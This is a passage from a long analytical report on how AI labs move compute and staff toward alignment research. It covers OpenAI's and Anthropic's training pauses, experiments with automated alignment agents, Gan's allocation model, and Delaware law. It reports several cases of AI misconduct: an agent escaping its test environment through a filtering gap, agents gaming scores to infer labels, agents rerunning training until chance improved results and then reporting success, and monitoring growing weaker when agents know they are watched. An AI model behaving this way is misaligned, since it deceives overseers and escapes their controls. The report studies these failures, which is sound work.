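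The pause covered a small part of OpenAI's work. Customer products, smaller training runs and most other research continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the paused work as one specific slice of high-risk training and testing. TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started or when it would end.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026, TIME) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety as it slowed training. This seems right for staff. OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin told the newsletter MTS that his job and those of many colleagues were increasingly turning towards aligning the models. Rebuilding the test environments also took a lot of engineering time that might otherwise have gone to capability research or products.

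There is less evidence on compute, though some clearly moved. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools, and it estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the monitored inference. In the invented lab with 1,000 chips, if 200 of the 500 capability chips were running models under such monitoring, the monitors would need another 40 chips. That is almost as many as the 50 the lab allots to all its safety research, but none of the 40 would be available for alignment experiments.

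OpenAI also said that it was moving safety and alignment jobs into its new, more secure environments before other work. This priority mattered because many jobs involving Astra could not run until the company had moved them, but it did not necessarily give safety more chips than before. Suppose safety jobs normally use 10 chips and capability jobs use 90. If OpenAI restores all the safety jobs but only 20 chips' worth of capability jobs, safety still uses 10 chips, but its share of the chips in use rises from 10 percent to 33 percent. That share falls back to 10 percent when the remaining capability jobs return.

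The only dollar figure comes from *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), in which outside experts said OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million of compute investigating the hack. That is a lot for one investigation, but less than Anthropic's safety research appears to use in a week.

Any chips that a pause frees have other uses. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI was so short of capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Not every research cluster can easily serve customers, but a manager with spare chips would at least have considered using them to meet this demand.

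OpenAI paused again that month. On 20 September an AI agent meant to retrieve information found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training its latest generation of models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but ChatGPT and its other products stayed in operation. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

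This time OpenAI said it would not restart the affected training run and would begin a new one with more alignment measures, so it lost at least some of the compute it had already used. How much it lost depends on how far the old run had got. The new run will also produce a more capable model, so counting all of its compute as alignment would overstate the shift. Two months later, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model, much as Anthropic had (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

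Anthropic had also paused some training, and its account shows how hard these decisions are to follow from outside. In mid-August the company argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. The dates suggest that the pause had begun or was about to begin when Anthropic argued that it didn't need one. Anthropic said most reinforcement learning had since resumed, but some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

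### Amounts, baselines and outside checks

| Case | What the company promised or moved | Baseline | Duration | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% of compute; the team reportedly got 1–2% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 | Anonymous sources only |
| Anthropic's product engineers | About 150 people, to security | No published team size | From April 2026 until the company meets its criteria | None reported |
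| Anthropic's model-building staff | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving | No published team size | Indefinite | Embedded evaluators could check |
| Anthropic's training delay | One pretraining run | Planned start in November | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators could check |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each frontier model in capability research | Immediate use | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Embedded evaluators could check |
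| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning | No published share of training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Review of the hack, not of the chips |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its latest models | No published share of compute | 20 September to 1 October | None reported |

The pledge is the only case with a percentage, and the people who expected resources from it seem to have received the least. Anthropic's transfers of model-building staff look like the strongest reallocation, since the staff came from capability work and have no return date. But the transfers are recent. More than 100 of those people were still moving on 30 November, and the company could quietly move staff back within months if a rival releases a better model.

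Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. The outside reviews so far cover what AI agents did in particular incidents and don't show which teams got chips afterward. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has published a review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and planned one for Anthropic, as ITPro reported.

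When Anthropic announced the training delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that the company could hardly fake something its chief executive had described so publicly, because an employee would expose it. That argument is reasonable for the delay, since everyone at the company would know if the run had started early, but it is less convincing for staff transfers. An engineer who officially joins the alignment team but spends half the week helping former colleagues with the next model may see nothing to report.

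Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could provide a better check. They have what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access" and could compare the team lists and compute records for October 2026 with those for April 2027, then publish the two percentages.

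## What alignment research gains from more people and chips

Even if outside evaluators confirmed that a lab had moved chips and staff to safety research, the lab might not get much more alignment research done. Extra resources help only if they supply what the research lacks, which may be compute, experienced researchers, access to the strongest models, or ideas.

### Theory, experiments and monitoring

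Theoretical work needs few chips. Theorists study questions such as when a model trained on easy tasks will behave the same way on hard ones, or how people can judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Progress depends mostly on ideas, and some goals may be out of reach however many people pursue them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For an architecture that can run any computation, no general procedure can always settle the question. For simpler feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in a practical amount of time. Theorists may still prove useful things about restricted systems or narrower properties, but this is work for a few strong mathematicians. A product engineer could write software for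 them but would probably be more useful elsewhere.

Experiments on large models need compute and access to the models, and money alone may not buy that access. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. An alignment team inside a lab is much better placed to get that access. If the team wants to test whether a model conceals its aims, a product engineer transferred to it could build the simulated office in which the model works, keep the training runs going and reduce the number of chips they need. Somebody with research experience still has to decide what behavior would count as concealment.

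Monitoring deployed models depends most on engineering, so it suits transferred staff best. MATS Research, which runs a training program for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier labs treat safety research as a separate job from putting safeguards into products. Product safeguards need senior software engineers, because a safeguard that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

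An engineer who helped build a lab's coding product could therefore be useful on its monitors within weeks, so Anthropic's choice to send product engineers to security, reliability and privacy looks sensible. But monitoring also has research problems that faster software won't fix. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know that someone is observing them.

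### Turning compute into research labor

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research is "bottlenecked by human researchers" because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI agents could do some of the work, a lab could use chips to ease the shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

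The weak "teacher" was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot answers was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct answers. If it learns from the teacher's answers instead and is right 70 percent of the time, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

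Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. With the invented scores above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6 percent of the time and the agents' student 79.4 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

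IFP summarizes this as a "97% performance improvement vs. 23%" with a similar time budget, which is misleading in two ways. The percentages are shares of a gap, not improvements in performance. The time budgets were similar only in calendar time, since the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Even so, $22 an hour is very cheap for research labor that gets results like this.

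The agents solved a small version of the problem, but their methods only partly carried over to other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They then tried one of the agents' top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the method badly for the larger model, and they tried only one way of getting judgments from it.

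Some agents also cheated by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct labels from the change in score. In the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, and so avoided the problem of learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide better evidence that results carry over. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

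Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a lab can afford many failed attempts by agents.

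Finally, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Still, labs would need models that can do this kind of work if they wanted each generation to help align the next.

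At these prices, people's time is a tighter constraint than money for agents. Anthropic's safety research probably uses about $28 million of compute a week, by the middle estimate given earlier, which would pay for more than 1,500 experiments the size of Wen and colleagues'. If one person needed a day to check each for cheating, Anthropic would need over 300 full-time checkers. Experiments on frontier models would cost far more, so Anthropic could run fewer of them, but people would still have to choose the problems and check the answers.

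### Questions without an automatic score

Both of these experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as if for a leading AI conference. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

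The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and chips for experiments. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests and settled for unconvincing negative results. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on.

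Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably have changed little. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. We still find the result fairly convincing, because the faults were basic and the AI reviewers had noticed many of them too.

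A score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved practically nothing. Newer models that seemed to have memorized the human paper did not match the human method either.

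Wen and colleagues' agents may have done better because they could recombine many known techniques and test each one in a couple of hours. Fast scoring helps agents find the best version of an idea, but it helps less when none of their ideas is good enough. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, so these limits may not last.

The agents' reports are more worrying for alignment. Both models in Epoch AI's test reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, then wrote this up as a success. Epoch AI's researchers could catch this because they had transcripts and a known human result to compare with. A lab has no known result to compare with when it studies whether its model would betray it in an untested situation.

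Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment contains many questions on which even experts' judgment is systematically wrong. If a lab trains agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people don't notice. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment, a mistaken assurance of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous model before that happens.

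More studies do not necessarily make researchers much less likely to miss a problem, because the studies may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a model's hidden aims. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten miss them, the overall chance is just over 10 percent, about a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more flaws than human ones, because copies of one model have the same training.

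On questions like these, Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that agents can run the experiments but can't yet replace experienced researchers. The risk that Bowkis and colleagues describe could grow as agents improve. Experts could easily see that the two rejected papers were bad, but might accept a better-written paper with a subtler mistake.

### Whether extra resources would go to waste

Opponents of a large shift can point to a shortage of supervisors. MATS Research found that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also finds plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. These findings rest largely on organizations' accounts of their own hiring, but they fit the experiments,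 in which agents lacked the same judgment that people take years to learn.

Short transfers look especially poor because newcomers need training. Suppose a lab moves 30 engineers to an alignment team. They produce nothing useful for the first three months, and each takes up one day a week of an experienced researcher's time. The team loses the work of six researchers over that period, or 18 researcher-months. After that, each newcomer does half as much as an experienced researcher and needs half a day of help a week, so the team gains the work of 12 researchers. It makes up its loss four and a half months after the transfer.

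With these invented figures, a six-week transfer would lose the team nine researcher-months, while a year-long transfer would gain it 90. Engineers who join a monitoring team would become a net gain sooner because they have less to learn. So the objection is a good reason to avoid transfers into alignment research that last only a few weeks, but not indefinite ones like Anthropic's.

Returns on compute can also fall quickly when many agents work on the same problem. Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own approaches, and the agents soon converged on a few, such as having the student train on its own answers. The agents progressed faster and reached a better final result when each started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues saw similar convergence, with 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy using one basic technique, but starting their agents from human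 researchers' ideas did not help. It is therefore unclear how much human direction improves the search, but nine more agents on the same problem would probably add less than the first nine.

A lab can postpone these falling returns by giving agents new problems, as long as someone has built reliable tests for them. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. Compute may also become scarce again as the tests get harder. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent can't try hundreds of methods if each trial takes a week.

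OpenAI's figures show that more compute and better tools can at least help researchers run more experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the record coincided with greater use of its coding agent and more available compute. But research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as experiments do. If running experiments takes 60 percent of a project's time and interpreting them takes the rest, running them ten times faster makes the whole project only about 2.2 times faster.

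### Building capacity before it is needed

The best reply to these objections is that the shortages are a reason to start early. If a lab waited to prepare until its research crossed the danger threshold in IFP's pacing proposal, the engineers in the example would still be slowing the alignment team down on balance four months later. Amodei worries about a dangerous swarm of agents in the next 6 to 12 months, so training the engineers could take up much of that time.

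Supervisors take even longer to train. If each one can train one more every two years, their number can at most double in that time, and a sudden increase in funding won't change that much. MATS Research therefore recommends developing people who can work more and more independently and eventually mentor others. A lab could also build tests and secure places to run them before it has enough staff or chips to use them fully. Some of this would look wasteful in a quarterly budget because it would sit idle until it was needed.

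Early investment can still go into the wrong skills. The organizations MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. An engineer who moves to alignment mainly to write code for experiments will be competing with agents that can already do much of that job. Senior engineers have better prospects because they notice design flaws in agents' code that junior engineers often accept. A lab that wants lasting capacity should therefore move some of its most experienced engineers to alignment, even though its product teams will least want to lose them.

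## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

Until new chips arrive, a lab can give its alignment team more chips only by taking them from customers, who immediately get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models for everyone. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out which source harms customers less for the same reduction in risk.

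### The lab in Gan's model

The model uses the scenario from Gan's paper on racing labs. In that scenario, going from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of human control. AI Futures Project gave those two numbers as an example, and Gan chose most of the other inputs, so the risks below are results of an assumed scenario, not estimates of the real danger.

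The lab starts with the same split as the invented lab earlier: 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Capability then advances at

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

where x is capability research's share and K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. The factor φ measures how much the lab's own models speed up research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets the exponent ε to one half, so extra chips bring diminishing returns.

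If the lab cuts research from 50 to 40.7 percent of its compute, the pace of research at a given capability and date falls to √(40.7/50), or about 90 percent, of its previous level. This adds about 1.2 months to an 18-month project. The delay would be two months if the lab's compute weren't growing.

The danger in any month is

danger = (a + b × pace) × e^(−S)

Here a is the danger of having the current model in use, b is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and both rise with capability. Slower capability research adds months of exposure to the current model but doesn't change the number of steps. S is safety knowledge, which builds up over time and reduces both dangers. The danger from any given model halves about every eight months with 5 percent of compute in safety research, and about every six months with 14.8 percent.

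Nobody has measured this rate. Gan picked it so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is AI Futures Project's guess at what a cap on each company's risk might achieve, and Gan decided to treat that cap as a pause.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimize risk within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from the service during the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute serving them, so cutting customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent removes 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they receive. This cut reaches the limit and raises safety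 research's share to 14.8 percent.

### What a slower frontier costs customers

Compute is equally useful for safety research whether it comes from customers or capability research, but only taking it from capability research delays new models. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new model arrives, though it also prolongs exposure to the existing model's risks. In Gan's scenario, the extra learning matters over five times as much as the extra exposure, so moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces danger 25 percent more than moving a point from customers.

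Capability research is therefore the better source of compute as long as slowing it causes customers less than 1.25 times the loss of a direct cut. Slower research hurts customers by delaying better models and by delaying the end of the development period, when capability research no longer needs its compute. The second loss depends on how many of the freed chips can serve customers. The table rescales Gan's figures so that a point taken directly from customers is a loss of 100 to them.

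| Customers' share of compute once development ends | Cost of waiting for better models | Cost of waiting for freed compute | Total cost of a point taken from research | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (freed chips can't serve them) | 75 | 19 | 94 | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 75 | 50 | 125 | Either |
| 95% (all freed chips can serve them) | 75 | 93 | 168 | Customers |

The middle row shows Gan's threshold. The loss from waiting for freed compute is 50 when ending development would raise the value of customers' service by 34 percent. If value grows with the square root of compute, a 34 percent gain takes about 1.8 times as much compute, which raises customers' share from 35.2 to 63.5 percent.

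A lab that can switch its training chips to serving customers as soon as training ends should take compute for safety work from customers now. A lab whose chips only suit training should also slow its capability research. In its share filing, Anthropic calls its compute fungible but warns of poorly suited infrastructure, which gives some support to each description.

Taking compute from customers to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent, and holding it there, lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. If freed chips can't serve customers, the best fixed split leaves customers at 45 percent, cuts research to 40.7 percent and gives safety 14.3 percent, which lowers the risk to 54.8 percent. With this limit on lost service, raising safety's share lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points, and taking the compute from research instead of customers lowers it by about 3 more.

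### Spending early or late

Changing when the lab does its safety research reduces risk more than changing whether the compute comes from customers or capability research. Gan finds that the risk falls to 52.1 percent if safety research gets 25.8 percent of compute for roughly the first year and 5 percent afterwards, with that compute taken from customers. A finer schedule, which starts with more than a third of compute in safety and winds down to 5 percent by about month 15, lowers the risk to 51.0 percent without delaying any model. Letting the regulator cut capability research too lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

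Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, and about three quarters of the danger arrives in the last three months. Using compute for safety early also takes less from customers, because a tenth of the lab's compute in month 18 is eight times as many chips as at the start, and each chip runs a better model by then.

Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. On this assumption, researchers with a 5 percent share learn no more per month at the end than at the start, even though they have eight times as many chips. If extra chips do speed up learning, the case for giving safety compute early is weaker.

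For a lab with 1,000 chips, the two-stage schedule raises the number of safety chips from 50 to 258 on the first day. That number grows with the lab to about 1,030 after a year, then drops to 200. A real lab would struggle with both the increase and the cut. It may not have enough experienced people to use five times as many chips at once. A year later, six months before finishing the most dangerous model, it would take away four fifths of its safety teams' compute and rely on what they had already learned.

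AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view of timing, arguing that slowing down is most valuable late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this with a one-year pause in which the research chips go to safety. Starting the pause immediately cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start lowers it further.

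Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive when models improve. If half of early knowledge stops applying to the strongest models, waiting two months helps negligibly. A long wait helps only if both happen. The best time to start the pause is then around month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting at once. By about month 17, a pause no longer lowers the risk, because the model the lab keeps running is already so dangerous.

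These results favor starting early, but a threefold rise in productivity may be too low an estimate. AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers on some problems that can be scored automatically, so much stronger models could make late research on such problems far more than three times as productive. Still, starting too early does little harm in Gan's comparison, and a lab that holds off could wait too long.

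### What would reverse the answer

In Gan's baseline, whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on whether more than 63.5 percent of the freed chips can serve customers. With other plausible inputs, one of the two is the better source regardless of that share.

| Input | Baseline | Research should pay in every case | Customers should pay in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
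| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Exponent ε linking research compute to pace | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Limit on customers' lost service | 11.5% | Above about 30% | At no limit tested |
| Exponent linking customers' compute to value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Productivity of safety research | 100% of Gan's assumption | At no level tested | Below about 14% |

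The larger capability research's share of compute, the less it is delayed by losing one percentage point. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That is well above the 64 percent in the table, though research's share may be lower. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work, because Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve.

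The limit on lost service matters because each point of compute taken from customers hurts them more when they have less left. Once they are down to 22 percent of compute, research is the better source for the next point, even if every freed chip could later serve customers. Bengio and colleagues want one third of research and development to go to safety. If all the added compute came from customers, safety would need 25 percent of all compute, because the added chips also enlarge research and development. Customers would drop from 45 to 25 percent and lose about a quarter of their service value. That loss is more than twice Gan's baseline limit but below the 30 percent loss at which research becomes the better source in every case.

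Whether customers or research should give up compute depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers diminishes. If value grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the best fixed split cuts research to 37.9 percent even when all freed chips can serve customers. Gan cites short-run estimates that a 1 percent rise in price reduces customers' use of language models by slightly more than 1 percent. If prices reflect the value of the last unit of use, this implies that value grows even more slowly than the fourth root of compute, so research should give up the compute. Customers may respond more strongly to prices in the long run, which would weaken this conclusion.

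There is less agreement about how much research slows when it loses chips. With an exponent of one, the cut from 50 to 40.7 percent would slow research to 81 percent of its original pace instead of 90. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace compute. The two are strong substitutes in one version of the analysis, but they can hardly replace each other in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. This substitutability is a different quantity from Gan's exponent, but a lab whose researchers can't make up for lost chips would slow down more, which favors taking the chips from customers.

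If safety research produces very little knowledge, slowing capability progress mostly prolongs exposure to dangerous models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes the extreme case where safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which uses up the full year of permitted delay, would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

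The starting risk doesn't affect whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threshold is still 63.5 percent, and moving compute from customers to alignment early lowers the risk to about 14 percent. The length of the development period hardly matters either. But the level of risk depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when development does. If the final model remains as dangerous to operate afterwards, a fixed rule that takes the compute from customers leaves a risk of 99 percent.

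Anthropic's accounts and customers' response to prices, the two inputs with some data behind them, both favor taking the compute from capability research. They are a better guide for Anthropic than the baseline, though neither is measured precisely enough to settle the question.

### When safety work also advances capability

A law might have to fix the shares of compute before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology, which vary, for example, in how productive safety research is or whether early knowledge fades. The regulator picks one permanent split that stays within both limits in all 13. When safety work doesn't make models more capable, committing in advance adds almost no risk. With the baseline limit on lost service, the risk is at most 0.15 points higher than a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved.

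Capability spillover changes this. Suppose each safety chip also advances capability a fifth as much as a research chip. If research has 50 percent of compute and safety rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, the lab moves about 2 percent faster at a given capability and date than it did before the rule. Customers get better models slightly sooner, so the rule hurts them less than the regulator expected.

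An informed regulator would use that slack to move more compute to safety, but one who had to commit beforehand couldn't count on it. In this case the fixed rule leaves a risk of 58.7 percent, while the best split would have left about 53.2 percent. The largest such gap among the 13 versions is 5.9 points.

Most of the gap is a missed opportunity, because the spillover itself raises the risk under the fixed rule by only 0.6 points. In Gan's tests, it is therefore more valuable to learn whether safety work speeds up capability than to learn whether safety work is unusually weak. A regulator could recover some of the loss by reviewing the shares as evidence comes in, which Gan's permanent splits don't allow.

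The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the spillover from something like training with human feedback could be much larger. Gan also assumes the regulator can see exactly which chips do safety work. A real lab could present capability research as safety research with a large spillover, and the regulator might not be able to tell.

### Rivals, revenue and the regulator

Gan's main model has one lab and represents its rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay. The regulator caps the lab's capability research at 50 percent of its compute. Gan's paper on racing labs removes that cap. When three labs must each devote 25 percent of their compute to safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. This is why the required safety share reduces risk so much less under competition.

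The result is exaggerated, because the labs modeled in that paper earn nothing from serving customers. A company with expenses like Anthropic's couldn't stop selling. But Anthropic's filing describes it as "first and foremost a research lab", and its finance chief says it protects a minimum of compute for model development. If the only rule were a minimum for safety compute, Anthropic would probably take at least some of that compute from customers, even if taking it from research were better. A regulator who wanted it to come from research would have to limit research directly or reserve some compute for customers.

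If one lab alone cut its customers' compute by 22 percent, many of them might switch to a rival, so the lab would lose more revenue than its customers would lose in service. Gan's model leaves this out because it measures service, not revenue, and assumes that the lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab earns. He defends that assumption on the grounds that labs buy most of their compute years ahead, but they still have to pay for it if revenue falls. AI Futures Project wants labs to keep serving outside customers partly so that they keep earning revenue. The risk of losing revenue is another reason to take safety compute from research, at least over the year or two that Gan studies.

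The regulator in the model is idealized too. It wants only to reduce the risk, it can see how the lab uses every chip, and the lab obeys it. Real regulators would have to decide how much service customers may lose, which partly determines whether customers or research gives up the compute. Labs and their customers would both lobby over that decision. Customers notice when a chatbot gets slower, but not when a model comes out three months later than it would have. A government might therefore find it easier to slow research than Gan's costs suggest, though the labs would oppose that.

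AI Futures Project also warns that governments may be malicious or incompetent. It considers compute shares harder to abuse than official judgments about each company's risk, because every company faces the same percentages and violations are easier to prove. Gan's early-spending schedule would lose some of this advantage. Its required safety share falls as models pass capability milestones, so someone must decide when a lab has passed one. Labs would gain by passing early and could train their models to do well on the regulator's test. A constant safety share avoids having to judge milestones, but in Gan's scenario it leaves the risk 6.7 points higher than the best schedule does.

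## Who inside a company can order a shift

No law sets how much compute a company must give to alignment, so each company decides. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives that decision to the board of directors. Boards delegate most such decisions to the chief executive, who delegates many of them to the heads of research and finance. A dispute over compute can therefore go from a budget meeting to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally to whoever elects the board.

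Suppose someone near the top of the invented lab with 1,000 chips wants to move 20 percent of research compute to alignment. Research uses 550 chips, so the shift would move 110, cutting capability research from 500 chips to 390 and raising safety from 50 to 160, or 29 percent of research compute. An 18-month program would take about six weeks longer, by the formula in Gan's model of racing labs. At Anthropic, the same shift would redirect about $92 million of compute a week, or $4.8 billion a year, on the middle estimate given earlier.

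### Directors, executives and stockholders

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors act by vote, so a single director can't order a shift. The chief executive could order one alone if the board hasn't reserved such decisions for itself. Boards usually approve the annual budget and the largest contracts, but a shift doesn't increase total spending, so it might fit within a budget the board has already approved.

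Stockholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but they can't run the business. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders may not use a bylaw to dictate a specific business decision to the board. Investors who wanted the 20 percent shift could pass a nonbinding resolution or elect directors who would order it.

### What a court would accept

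A stockholder might sue over sales lost because the shift delayed a model's release. The court would start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and for the company's benefit. Unless the stockholder can rebut that presumption, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. The board should win if it compared the order with a smaller shift and asked what a six-week delay would cost, even if a rival then took many of the company's customers.

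Directors can lose this protection by being careless. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. A board that redirected $4.8 billion of compute after one phone call would run a similar risk, though many Delaware charters now spare directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

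The directors of an ordinary corporation also need to connect an order to shift resources to its stockholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court rejected the site's public-service culture as a defense for a measure that craigslist's controlling stockholders had taken against eBay, a minority owner. Alphabet's directors could safely argue that alignment work prevents accidents that would drive customers away. Their legal position would be weaker if they said that stockholders must accept lower profits to make humanity safer.

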